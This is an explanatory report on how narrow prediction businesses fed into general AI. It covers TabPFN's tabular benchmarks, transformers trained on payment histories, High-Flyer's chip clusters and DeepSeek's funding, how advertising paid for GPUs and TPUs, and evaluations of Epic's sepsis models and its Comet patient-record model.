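The researchers compared TabPFN with other methods on 29 classification tables. They rescaled the AUROC on each table so that the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0. With standard settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the tree methods. After tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. The rescaling makes the gap look larger than it is. If the methods on one table had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84, the tuned lead of 0.13 would be a real difference of about 0.005. TabPFN was also faster, taking 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rivals that the researchers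 had tuned for four hours.

TabPFN learned from synthetic tables rather than from business records such as FICO's pooled payments or the banks' decades of loan files. Hollmann and colleagues chose this approach partly to avoid problems with privacy, copyright and scarce data. Training took two weeks on only eight consumer graphics cards.

### The standings in 2026

TabArena, the main public ranking of methods for tables, covers 51 tables of 748 to 150,000 rows. When the ranking opened in June 2025, *TabArena* (2025) called gradient-boosted trees "still strong contenders" and found that foundation models did best on the smaller tables. By September 2026 foundation models had moved well ahead, as these results from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) show.

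| Method | Elo rating | Average gain from switching to the best method for each table |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1,910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM, from Google | 1,780 | 6.1% |
| LightGBM trees, tuned and combined | 1,404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost trees, tuned and combined | 1,394 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost trees, tuned and combined | 1,352 | 17.1% |

*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the Elo ratings come from wins, ties and losses on the same test data, and that a difference in rating predicts how often one method will beat another. TabPFN-3.5 is rated 462 points above LightGBM, which implies that it would win about 93% of the time, though often by a small amount.

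Prior Labs, the company that sells TabPFN, produced these figures. Five of the TabArena paper's seven authors are on its list of contributors, as is Grinsztajn, who had shown in 2022 that trees were better. LeCun is a scientific adviser. TabArena's code is public, so rivals can check the results, but the ranking isn't fully independent of the company at the top of it. The results broadly agree with those of Baesens and colleagues, who found an earlier TabPFN to be one of the two best methods on loan defaults. The medical study *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* is one comparison that doesn't favour the newer models.

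Fraud detectors are trained on much larger tables than most of these, and the payments they score always come later than those in the training data. *Beyond IID* tested 11 methods on 142 tables and found that trees and conventional neural networks still led on the largest ones. They also led when the test covered groups missing from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps but that tuned conventional networks remain ahead on large tables and on tests with later data. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows. The newest tabular models are therefore weakest on the kind of data that card issuers have most of.

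### Payment histories as text

Falcon's designers chose its inputs by hand. Several financial companies have since trained transformers on raw payment histories, just as LeCun's network learned from pixels instead of hand-made features. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Revolut, a digital bank. Visa and Ant International have published their own, and Stripe and the Brazilian bank Nubank have announced models of this kind.

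The first step is to turn each payment into tokens. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, explains that PRAGMA breaks an event into tokens that each combine a key, a value and a time. Suppose a customer spends £42.50 at Marston Books on a Tuesday evening. One token might pair "amount" with £42.50 and another "type of merchant" with bookshop. The description becomes pieces of words, as in a language model. Revolut trained PRAGMA on 24 billion such events from 26 million customers, and the largest version has a billion parameters.

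During pretraining, Revolut hides some of the tokens and PRAGMA predicts them from the rest, so nobody has to label payments as honest or fraudulent at this stage. The company can then train a simple linear model on PRAGMA's internal numbers to detect fraud, score credit or estimate how much a customer will be worth to the bank. Pretraining makes the rarity of fraud less of a problem, because PRAGMA has already learned what normal spending looks like.

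Visa's model TREASURE, trained on six billion transactions, instead predicts each cardholder's next one. A payment can be almost any amount, so the model predicts a log-normal distribution rather than choosing from a list of tokens as a language model does. This curve suits quantities that vary by percentages. For one customer it might centre on $40 and give a probability of about two-thirds to amounts between $24 and $66. A $900 payment would then be very unlikely, but it could still be legitimate, such as for a new sofa. *TREASURE* (2025) also emphasises signals from Visa's own network that an earlier model left out, such as the codes banks send when they decline a payment.

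Only the companies that built these models have published gains from them. Ostroukhov and colleagues report that PRAGMA did better than the alternatives on several tasks. On one of these tasks, predicting whether a subscription payment would repeat the next month, *CADENCE* reports that the gain was modest and hardly grew when the model became a hundred times larger. This result covers only one task, but it contrasts with language models, which have improved greatly with size.

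The most impressive claim is from Ant International. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that their model cut the rate of losses by 37.88% compared with the company's XGBoost system in a four-month trial on live payments. A live trial is much better evidence than a test on old data, because criminals can respond to the new model. But the model combines payment sequences, tables and a graph of relationships, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. In a separate test, the pretrained model did better with a quarter of the fraud labels than a model without pretraining did with all of them, which supports the idea that pretraining helps when labelled fraud is scarce.

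### Which way the methods travelled

These payment models clearly borrow methods from language modeling. Visa's researchers argue in *TransactionGPT* (2025), a paper on another of the company's models, that a transformer should be able to forecast purchases from past purchases just as language models predict words from earlier words. *TREASURE* likewise places its model in a line of work that includes GPT. Hollmann and colleagues say that TabPFN relies on in-context learning, which researchers first observed in large language models.

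The financial companies added ideas of their own, including ways to represent amounts and merchants. *TransactionGPT* also lists strict limits on response time among the requirements for a payments model. But the companies developed these ideas after general models existed, mainly to fit a borrowed design to payments. Developers have adapted the same design to patients' medical histories and factory sensor readings, and they could take it directly from language research without help from banks.

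There is no sign that anyone has used one of the payment models outside payments and banking. The uses Revolut reports are all decisions about a bank's customers, and Ant's model detects payment risk. TabPFN works across many fields, but its developers built it without payment records. Companies also have strong reasons not to share models trained on their customers' spending, since competitors could use them and criminals could study them.

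General models would almost certainly have arrived at the same time if card issuers had never bought a fraud detector. Backpropagation was available before Falcon, the transformer came from research on translation, and language models learned from text. Falcon's main effect may be that it gave banks decades of practice in running and checking a learning system before general models went on sale.

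## How trading and advertising profits and chips reached AI laboratories

High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that predicts share prices, bought about 10,000 advanced chips in 2021 and founded DeepSeek, a laboratory for general AI, two years later. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. HNC and FICO sold fraud detection for decades but did not found a laboratory of this kind. No other narrow analytics business has supplied resources so directly to a leading AI laboratory, although advertising companies have spent far more.

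### How High-Flyer predicts share prices

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning computer models choose its investments. Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* translates an interview in which the fund's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, explained the method. Neural networks use share prices, trading volumes, economic figures and some less conventional data to predict how each share price will change over a set period. Other software then picks the portfolio and places the orders. Lu said the fund had tried machine learning on live data as early as 2015 and had built all its products around AI by 2018.

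The predictions need to be only slightly better than chance. Suppose a fund makes 10,000 purchases of 100,000 yuan each, gaining 2% when it is right and losing 2% when it is wrong. If it is right 55% of the time, it gains 2,000 yuan on 5,500 purchases and loses 2,000 yuan on 4,500, for a profit of 2 million yuan before trading costs. Lu thought such opportunities were common in China because small investors did much of the trading and often acted on emotion.

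A fund can't keep raising its profits by placing larger bets, because large orders move prices against the buyer. In 2020 Lu estimated that High-Flyer's strategies could handle a little over 50 billion yuan. A successful fund can therefore earn more than it can usefully put back into trading. For example, a fund that managed 50 billion yuan for clients and charged a hypothetical 1% a year plus 20% of gains would collect 0.5 billion yuan from the annual fee and 1 billion from a 10% gain. A fund of this size could therefore afford expensive computers. Lu said High-Flyer was putting about 70% of its annual revenue into research and development.

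This income is unreliable. Pekingnology quotes a Wall Street Journal report that High-Flyer's funds lost an average of 9.5% in early 2024, when many Chinese quantitative funds had to sell shares in the same small companies at once. Bloomberg reported that High-Flyer's funds gained about 57% on average in 2025.

### From one graphics card to 10,000

High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the fund's build-up of chips in his first public interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023). The fund started with a single graphics card and had about 100 by 2015. In 2019 it founded an AI company, which spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster (a group of computers that can work on one task together) with 1,100 graphics chips, or GPUs. The second cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Yu reports that by 2023 no more than five companies in China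 had over 10,000 GPUs. Apart from High-Flyer, the ones she mentions were large technology firms.

High-Flyer had bought A100s before October 2022, when the US government restricted their export to China. A Chinese company that decided to build a language model after ChatGPT came out that November could no longer simply order them. Liang began hiring for a language-model team at about that time, and in May 2023 High-Flyer named the new organisation DeepSeek. DeepSeek was short of people at first, so the fund lent it some staff.

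### What the second cluster was built to do

Three years later, the engineers who built Fire-Flyer 2 described it in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). They explain how they got about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 system at half the cost, or roughly 1.6 times as much computing per dollar.

Most of the saving came from cheaper connections. In Nvidia's system, fast links join all eight GPUs in a machine to one another. High-Flyer bought a version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, so its GPUs had to exchange data through the rest of the computer. High-Flyer also used a simpler network between machines, with 122 switches instead of the 1,320 that Nvidia's design would have needed.

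Slow connections are a problem because GPUs that train a network together have to keep exchanging results. Each GPU holds a copy of the network and works on different examples. If one GPU's examples give a slope of −0.4 for a weight and another's give −0.2, both GPUs need the average, −0.3, before they can change that weight. They have to do this for every weight after each batch.

Nvidia's software passes these numbers from GPU to GPU. High-Flyer's engineers wrote a replacement, HFReduce, which copies the numbers into each machine's main memory. The machine's ordinary processor adds up the numbers from its eight GPUs, exchanges totals with other machines and sends the final total back to the GPUs. On Fire-Flyer 2, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between machines, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's software.

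The cheap design worked because the engineers were not planning for very large models. An and colleagues say that most of the popular networks then had fewer than a billion parameters, so each fit easily on one GPU. Language models with tens of billions of parameters don't fit, so engineers have to divide even single layers between GPUs, which then exchange data constantly. When High-Flyer turned to such models, it added fast bridges that joined the GPUs in pairs. The engineers had left room for these bridges in 2021 but not bought them, partly to save money.

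High-Flyer had therefore built a cluster for deep learning in general and later adapted it to language models. The cluster's software was useful for both. One program shared the machines among researchers by pausing jobs, saving their progress and resuming them later, and could keep the GPUs busy 99% of the time. Another saved a model's state every five minutes, so a hardware fault would erase only a few minutes of a training run that might last months.

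### Which DeepSeek models used it

An and colleagues say that Fire-Flyer 2 "supports the training tasks" of six DeepSeek models or model families, including the first general language model, DeepSeek LLM, and its successor V2. DeepSeek may not have trained all of them entirely on that cluster. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the paper on DeepSeek's programming model, mentions both A100s and H800s, a newer Nvidia chip. Its description of the A100 machines, with eight GPUs linked in pairs, matches Fire-Flyer 2. DeepSeek trained the model with HAI-LLM, a program High-Flyer had written.

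The two models that made DeepSeek famous relied mainly on the newer chips. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, says DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s over 55 days, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. That is about $2 per chip per hour, so the figure is closer to a rental price for one training run than to the cost of running a laboratory. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the team tested its method on a smaller model using A100s, then used 512 H800s for the full-size models.

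| Model | Release | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | By January 2024 | A100s and H800s |
| DeepSeek LLM, Math, VL, V2, Coder-V2 and Prover-V1.5 | By August 2024 | Fire-Flyer 2's A100s, possibly with others |
| V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s |
| R1 | January 2025 | 512 H800s, after experiments on A100s |

DeepSeek therefore got its start and tested ideas on the trading fund's cluster. It trained its best-known models on the H800s, which the fund's profits probably also paid for. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, in its introduction to a second interview with Liang from July 2024, describes the laboratory as fully funded by High-Flyer. It also quotes one analyst's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, far more than the company had disclosed.

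### Whether trading needed the chips

Liang denies that High-Flyer needed 10,000 GPUs to predict share prices. If it had, DeepSeek would be a by-product of narrow analytics. He told Yu that the large models were "not directly related to quants or finance", and that for investment alone "just a few cards would be enough". He said the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do, and compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

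Lu had given a different account three years earlier. He said the fund's models had become too complex for general-purpose computers, and that its AI cluster allowed work on them that had been impossible before. He also expected the computing power to help the fund trade faster in future.

Both men had reasons to put it as they did. Lu ran a fund that competed for clients, so it suited him to present expensive computers as an investment advantage. Liang was recruiting researchers for a new laboratory and probably wanted to show that he cared about the science. But Lu was speaking in June 2020, before Fire-Flyer 2 existed, about a cluster of roughly 1,100 GPUs, and even then he conceded that the benefits did not show up immediately in the fund's results. Trading most likely gave High-Flyer a real use for the first cluster, though perhaps not for all of it, but little need for one nine times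 as large.

The difference in the amount of data supports the same conclusion. Ten years of minute-by-minute prices for 5,000 shares make about 3 billion records, assuming 240 trading minutes a day and 250 trading days a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 times as many. This comparison is rough, because a fund can also buy more detailed records of individual orders, but share prices still provide far less material than text.

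Liang's account of his motives also has a weak point. He said GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that AI would need a great deal of computing power, but his engineers built Fire-Flyer 2 for networks much smaller than language models and added the fast bridges only later. He may have foreseen the need for many chips without foreseeing what kind of model they would train. Hindsight may also have influenced his account, since the purchase paid off.

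The interview suggests that High-Flyer's interest in AI came before its interest in trading. Liang had studied AI at Zhejiang University and by 2008 was convinced it would change the world. He and his colleagues tried to apply it in several fields before they succeeded in finance. Trading was thus partly a way for them to make a living from AI. This weakens any claim that price prediction led them to general AI, but the fund still mattered, because they could hardly have afforded 10,000 GPUs without it.

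DeepSeek took over money, chips, staff and the software for running large clusters from the fund. There is no sign that it used the fund's trading models or market data. The staff contribution may have been modest, since Liang said in 2024 that the people behind V2 were mostly new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing and others only a few years out of university.

### Why other funds did not do the same

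Many quantitative funds have money, strong programmers and their own clusters. If those were enough, several other funds should have imitated High-Flyer by 2023. The American funds Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma are much older, and neither has produced a laboratory like DeepSeek. High-Flyer also had rivals of similar standing in China, where investors called it and three other funds the "Four Celestials of Quant".

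The best explanation is probably that a fund's owner decides how to spend its spare money. The computer scientist David Shaw founded the American fund D. E. Shaw and later set up a research company that builds supercomputers to simulate how proteins move. Jim Simons, the mathematician behind Renaissance, gave a large part of his fortune to mathematics and basic science. Liang chose general AI, though he told Yu that he could not find a commercial reason for it. He said venture capitalists were wary because they wanted products and a profitable exit, but as founder of both the fund and the laboratory, he didn't need to persuade them.

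China's campaign against quantitative trading doesn't seem to explain High-Flyer's move into language models, though such pressure would give a fund good reason to look for a different business. High-Flyer announced the move in April 2023, ten months before the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges froze one large fund's accounts for three days after it sold about $360 million of shares in less than a minute.

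High-Flyer also had the chips before most Chinese companies wanted them. Liang said that cloud providers had no strong reason to build large training clusters until 2022, when makers of self-driving cars were ready to rent them. In the United States, Google and Microsoft could already supply AI laboratories with far more computing power than any trading fund could, so an American fund with 10,000 chips would have had less of an advantage.

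In January 2026 a laboratory backed by another Chinese fund, High-Flyer's major rival Ubiquant, released a set of open programming models called IQuest-Coder. This was three years after High-Flyer's announcement, and DeepSeek had already shown that a fund could succeed at developing AI models, so the release may owe more to DeepSeek's example than to anything that trading requires.

### DeepSeek turns to outside investors

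In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, only the ban on advanced chips. Two years later, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, DeepSeek had decided to raise outside capital for computing power and better staff benefits. Until then it had relied on High-Flyer for funding.

DeepSeek's first funding round, in June 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). A luggage maker that had invested through a fund disclosed that the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. The press also reported a figure of 500 billion yuan, which was the valuation DeepSeek wanted for its next round.

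The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan himself. All the other investors except a state-backed AI fund had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, with no votes and no right to withdraw for five years. Liang told investors that he put research on general AI ahead of short-term profit, much as he had told Yu in 2023.

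The second round was twice as large. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reported in October that DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan, against an initial target of 50 billion. The battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among the largest investors. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cited company records that also list China Mobile and China Telecom as investors.

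These sums far exceed the fund's original contribution. Outsiders put about 30 billion yuan into the first round alone, thirty times the cost of Fire-Flyer 2. The laboratory now has customers as well. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that Liang told investors in September annualised revenue had reached $1 billion. It also says DeepSeek still uses Nvidia's chips for its most complex training but is moving more of the work to Chinese ones. Leaked minutes of a July investor meeting, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, suggest that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 processors.

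High-Flyer's money mattered most between 2021 and 2025, when few others would have paid for this kind of research. Without it, DeepSeek would probably not exist, or would have had to sell products early like a more ordinary start-up. General models would still have arrived when they did, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before High-Flyer named its laboratory. DeepSeek's influence came later and was mostly on price and openness. It started a price war in China by pricing its V2 model at about one-seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo, and anyone can download and run its models.

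### Advertising and recommendation

Advertising is the largest commercial use of prediction, and it relies on a calculation much like the loan model's. When someone opens a page, the company estimates the chance that they will click on each available advertisement and multiplies it by what the advertiser will pay for a click. An advertisement with a 1% chance and a price of $2 is worth 2 cents to show. One with a 6% chance and a price of 50 cents is worth 3 cents, so the company shows that one. A slight improvement in these estimates, repeated over billions of pages a day, is worth a lot of money. Companies also use this kind of model to choose which videos and posts to recommend, which keeps people on the site longer, so they see more advertisements.

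Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, acquired a large stock of GPUs because of its work on recommending content. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had fallen behind TikTok in short videos and lacked the computing power to catch up quickly. Meta's short-video product, Reels, drew on videos by people all over the world instead of posts from a user's friends, so the company had to score far more candidates. Zuckerberg ordered enough GPUs for Reels and the news feed, then doubled the order so that Meta would not run short again. He expected the extra chips to be used to train large models, probably for recommending content. Meta later used such chips for Llama, its family of language models.

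Zuckerberg, like Liang, was explaining a purchase after it had turned out well. By Liang's account, trading could have managed with a few cards, whereas Meta urgently needed about half of its order for recommendation. Meta is therefore the better example of a company whose need for narrow prediction led it to buy chips that it later used for general AI.

Google designed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at the company explained why in a 2017 paper, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. In 2013 Google worked out that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would double the computing power its data centres needed. Buying that many ordinary processors would have been very expensive, so Google designed, built and installed the specialised TPU in 15 months.

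The first TPU could run trained networks but not train them. Google's immediate concern was speech recognition rather than advertising, but both were narrow uses, and advertising paid for the project. Later TPUs could also train networks, and Google has used them for its Gemini models. Recommendation models directly influenced the design of the fourth generation, which has special circuits for looking up embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual users, videos or products. Google said these circuits made recommendation models five to seven times faster while taking up only about 5% of the chip. They help language models much less, because those models mainly multiply large grids of numbers.

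Advertising profits also paid for people and software. Google employed the researchers who introduced the transformer, and it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Facebook's AI researchers developed PyTorch, which much of the field now uses to build its models, and An and colleagues compared High-Flyer's own programs against it. The transformer itself came out of work on translation, not advertising technology.

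The spending has since grown much larger. Meta had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year. Not all of that is for general AI, because the same data centres also run the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gets about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising. Both companies can therefore fund general models largely from the earnings of an older business, as High-Flyer did, but on a far larger scale.

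### Laboratories with no analytics business

OpenAI and Anthropic are the main evidence that a laboratory doesn't need a trading or advertising business behind it. Both became leaders in general AI with investors' money, without a fund or an advertising network to support them. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May. Anthropic's round was almost nine times the size of DeepSeek's first.

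OpenAI and Anthropic are only partly independent of advertising. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, which also trains models on Google's TPUs and in October 2025 announced a deal for up to a million of them. Ilya Sutskever worked at Google before he helped to found OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a former Google employee. Both laboratories build on the transformer, which Google researchers developed. But OpenAI's most important early backer was Microsoft, which earns most of its money from software and cloud computing, and Amazon, another large investor in Anthropic, depends mainly on retail and cloud services. Rich technology companies would have had money for AI even without the profits from predicting ad clicks.

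Removing the whole advertising industry from the history would still change more than removing High-Flyer, or the fraud detectors and check readers. Google would have had much less to spend on research in the 2010s, and Meta would have had no reason to buy so many GPUs. Universities were already working on attention before 2017, and computer games had given Nvidia a market for its chips, so general models would very likely have come anyway. But they could plausibly have come several years later, a larger effect than that of any other narrow business considered so far. Google's profits also depended on its dominance of web search, which gave advertisers few alternatives, so better prediction accounts for only part of the money.

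## Epic's hospital predictions, from a sepsis score to a model of whole patient records

Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital records software, has mostly applied methods from other people's research to its customers' data, whereas Google and Meta spent advertising profits on developing general AI. Between 2018 and 2025, Epic moved from logistic regression to boosted trees and then to a transformer for its predictions about patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that Epic has 43.7% of the acute-care market and that more than 325 million patients have records in its software.

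The first two generations predicted sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning even a few hours ahead would be valuable.

### The first sepsis score

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The score came from a penalized logistic regression, the same method as the loan model but with a penalty on large weights. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes from data such as the patient's age, test results and medication, and alerted staff when the score passed a cut-off.

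Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but outside researchers got worse results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of about 923,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, results at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.72.

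*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's use of antibiotics as an input may have been part of the problem. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so they learn little from a score that rises in response to the order.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Alerts appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those, or 7.6%. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis without any alert. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis at some point, the alert came too late for half, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Staff could see the alerts throughout the study, which may have distorted the results, because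 the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for blood cultures and antibiotics that an alert might have prompted.

### Version 2 at four health systems

For version 2, released in 2022, Epic switched to gradient-boosted trees. The model uses 66 inputs drawn from 900 candidates, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital can tune version 2 on its own past patients before switching it on.

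Wong's team tested the new model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. Each system had just started using version 2 for its alerts and kept version 1 running unseen, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. They counted a patient as having sepsis if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened by a set amount. They ignored any score after that point. For each health system, they found the cut-off at which version 2 caught 60% of cases.

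| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model correctly left alone | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
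| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 beat version 1 at all four health systems on every measure. But version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, better than in most of the earlier studies, so comparing version 2 with the pooled figure of 0.65 exaggerates the improvement. The trees probably account for only part of the improvement, because Epic also addressed criticisms of version 1 and each health system had tuned the new model on local data. On credit data, trees alone improved results by only a few hundredths.

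The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Patients who develop sepsis midway through a long stay often have several other illnesses that can produce similar signs. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral hospitals, which treat many such patients. The cut-offs also differed widely. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed many more of its cases.

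Michigan's figures also leave out some of the hardest patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis had begun by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases.

### Why most of the alerts are false

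Sepsis is uncommon even among hospital patients, so false alarms outnumber correct ones, as they do in fraud detection. By the researchers' count, 41 of every 1,000 visits to the Michigan hospital involved sepsis. At 60% sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it catches), the model flags about 25 of those 41. At 83% specificity (the share of patients without sepsis it doesn't flag), it also wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Of the 188 patients flagged, 25, or about 13%, have sepsis.

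Specificity matters so much because it applies to patients without sepsis, who are the larger group. If the model had the same 96% specificity at Michigan as at MetroHealth, it would wrongly flag only 38 patients, and about 39% of those it flagged would have sepsis.

This calculation counts each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays five days gets 480 of them. Wong and colleagues also judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that standard, staff would have to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one case. Over the whole hospital stay, the number was 4 to 8. The researchers therefore thought the score might work better for keeping a watchlist of patients than for prompting immediate action.

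Tuttle's team found an even larger difference between the two ways of counting. In a preprint, they tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Staff could not see the scores, so the model had no effect on treatment. When the team used each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every correct one. When they judged each score separately, with an eight-hour limit, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the model gave 24 false alerts for every correct one.

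Much of the difference comes from how long patients stay. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. A short stay gives the model few chances to raise a false alarm, and judging each patient by a single score hides repeated alarms. When the researchers evaluated each score separately, they compared patients at the same hour of their stays, which is closer to what a ward nurse needs.

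Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. This reduces interruptions, but a false alarm can mute a correct alert that would have followed. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Neither study shows whether version 2 saves lives, because neither compared patients' survival with and without it.

Hospitals don't automatically replace a narrow model when a better one comes out, even from the same supplier. In August 2025, three years after version 2 came out, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations still ran version 1. The first critical outside study of version 1 had appeared in 2021. Switching may be slow partly because a hospital has to tune the new model, choose a cut-off and check the results.

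### How Comet simulates a patient's future

Epic also sold separate models for other predictions, including hospital readmission, sudden deterioration and missed appointments. Each needed its own outcome definition and fitted formula. Comet, a family of models that Epic introduced in 2025, makes many kinds of predictions from a single set of parameters. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues explain how it works in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025). Most of the researchers work at Epic, with co-authors from Microsoft Research and Yale.

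The data come from Cosmos, a collection of records that 310 health systems share after removing patients' names and other identifying details. The Comet team selected 118 million adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years. Their records from 2012 to 2025 contain 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results.

The first step is to turn these events into tokens. Here is an invented visit by a patient with diabetes, along with the time until the next one:

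| Event | Tokens |
|---|---|
| An office visit begins in family medicine | start of office visit, family medicine |
| The doctor records diabetes with nerve damage (code E11.42) | E11, 42 |
| A long-term blood sugar test comes back fairly high | name of test, eighth tenth of results |
| The doctor prescribes metformin (code A10BA02) | A10, BA, 02 |
| The visit ends | end of office visit |
| Four months pass | 3–6 months |

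Splitting the codes lets related events share tokens. Every diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes starts with E11, so the model can transfer what it learns from common forms of the disease to rarer ones. Comet needs only 7,105 different tokens.

Comet learns by predicting the next token, as a language model does. For example, it might learn to predict a diabetes drug after "E11" and a high blood sugar result.

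To make a forecast, Comet starts with a real patient's record and gives every token a probability of coming next. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats this up to 2,000 times. Each time token moves the date forward, with "3–6 months" counted as √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months. Each run produces one possible future for the patient, and a second run from the same record will usually produce a different one.

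The program estimates the probability of an event by counting the simulated futures that contain it. Suppose it simulates 80 futures to estimate a patient's risk of a stroke within three years. Six contain a stroke, 70 reach the three-year mark without one, and four hit the 2,000-token limit before either happens. The program leaves out those four, so the estimate is 6/76, or about 8%. It can use the same 80 futures to estimate the patient's chance of kidney disease or expected number of hospital visits, with no further training.

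### Results on 78 tasks

Waxler's team trained three sizes of Comet, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and tested them on 78 tasks using patients held out of training. For comparison, they trained single-task models, including logistic regressions, boosted trees and, for some tasks, transformers, each on up to 5 million patient histories. The largest Comet model, Comet-L, had the following record against the best single-task model, as measured by AUROC.

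| What the models predicted | Tasks on which Comet-L was ahead |
|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | 10 of 14 |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | 4 of 10, with 2 ties |
| Outcomes in hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) | 0 of 8 |
| Sudden worsening of a long-term illness | 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | 1 of 6 |
| Which disease of the liver, pancreas, bile system or joints a patient had | 18 of 18 |
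| Readmission within 30 days | 1 of 1 |

Comet-L's 18 out of 18 is less impressive than it looks, because the specialists scored between 0.44 and 0.61 on these tasks, roughly the same as guessing. The researchers trained the specialists to pick out each disease from a broad mix of patients, which is closer to real use, but tested them on patients who all had similar diseases. Specialists trained to tell similar diseases apart might have done much better. The readmission result is more convincing, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.72.

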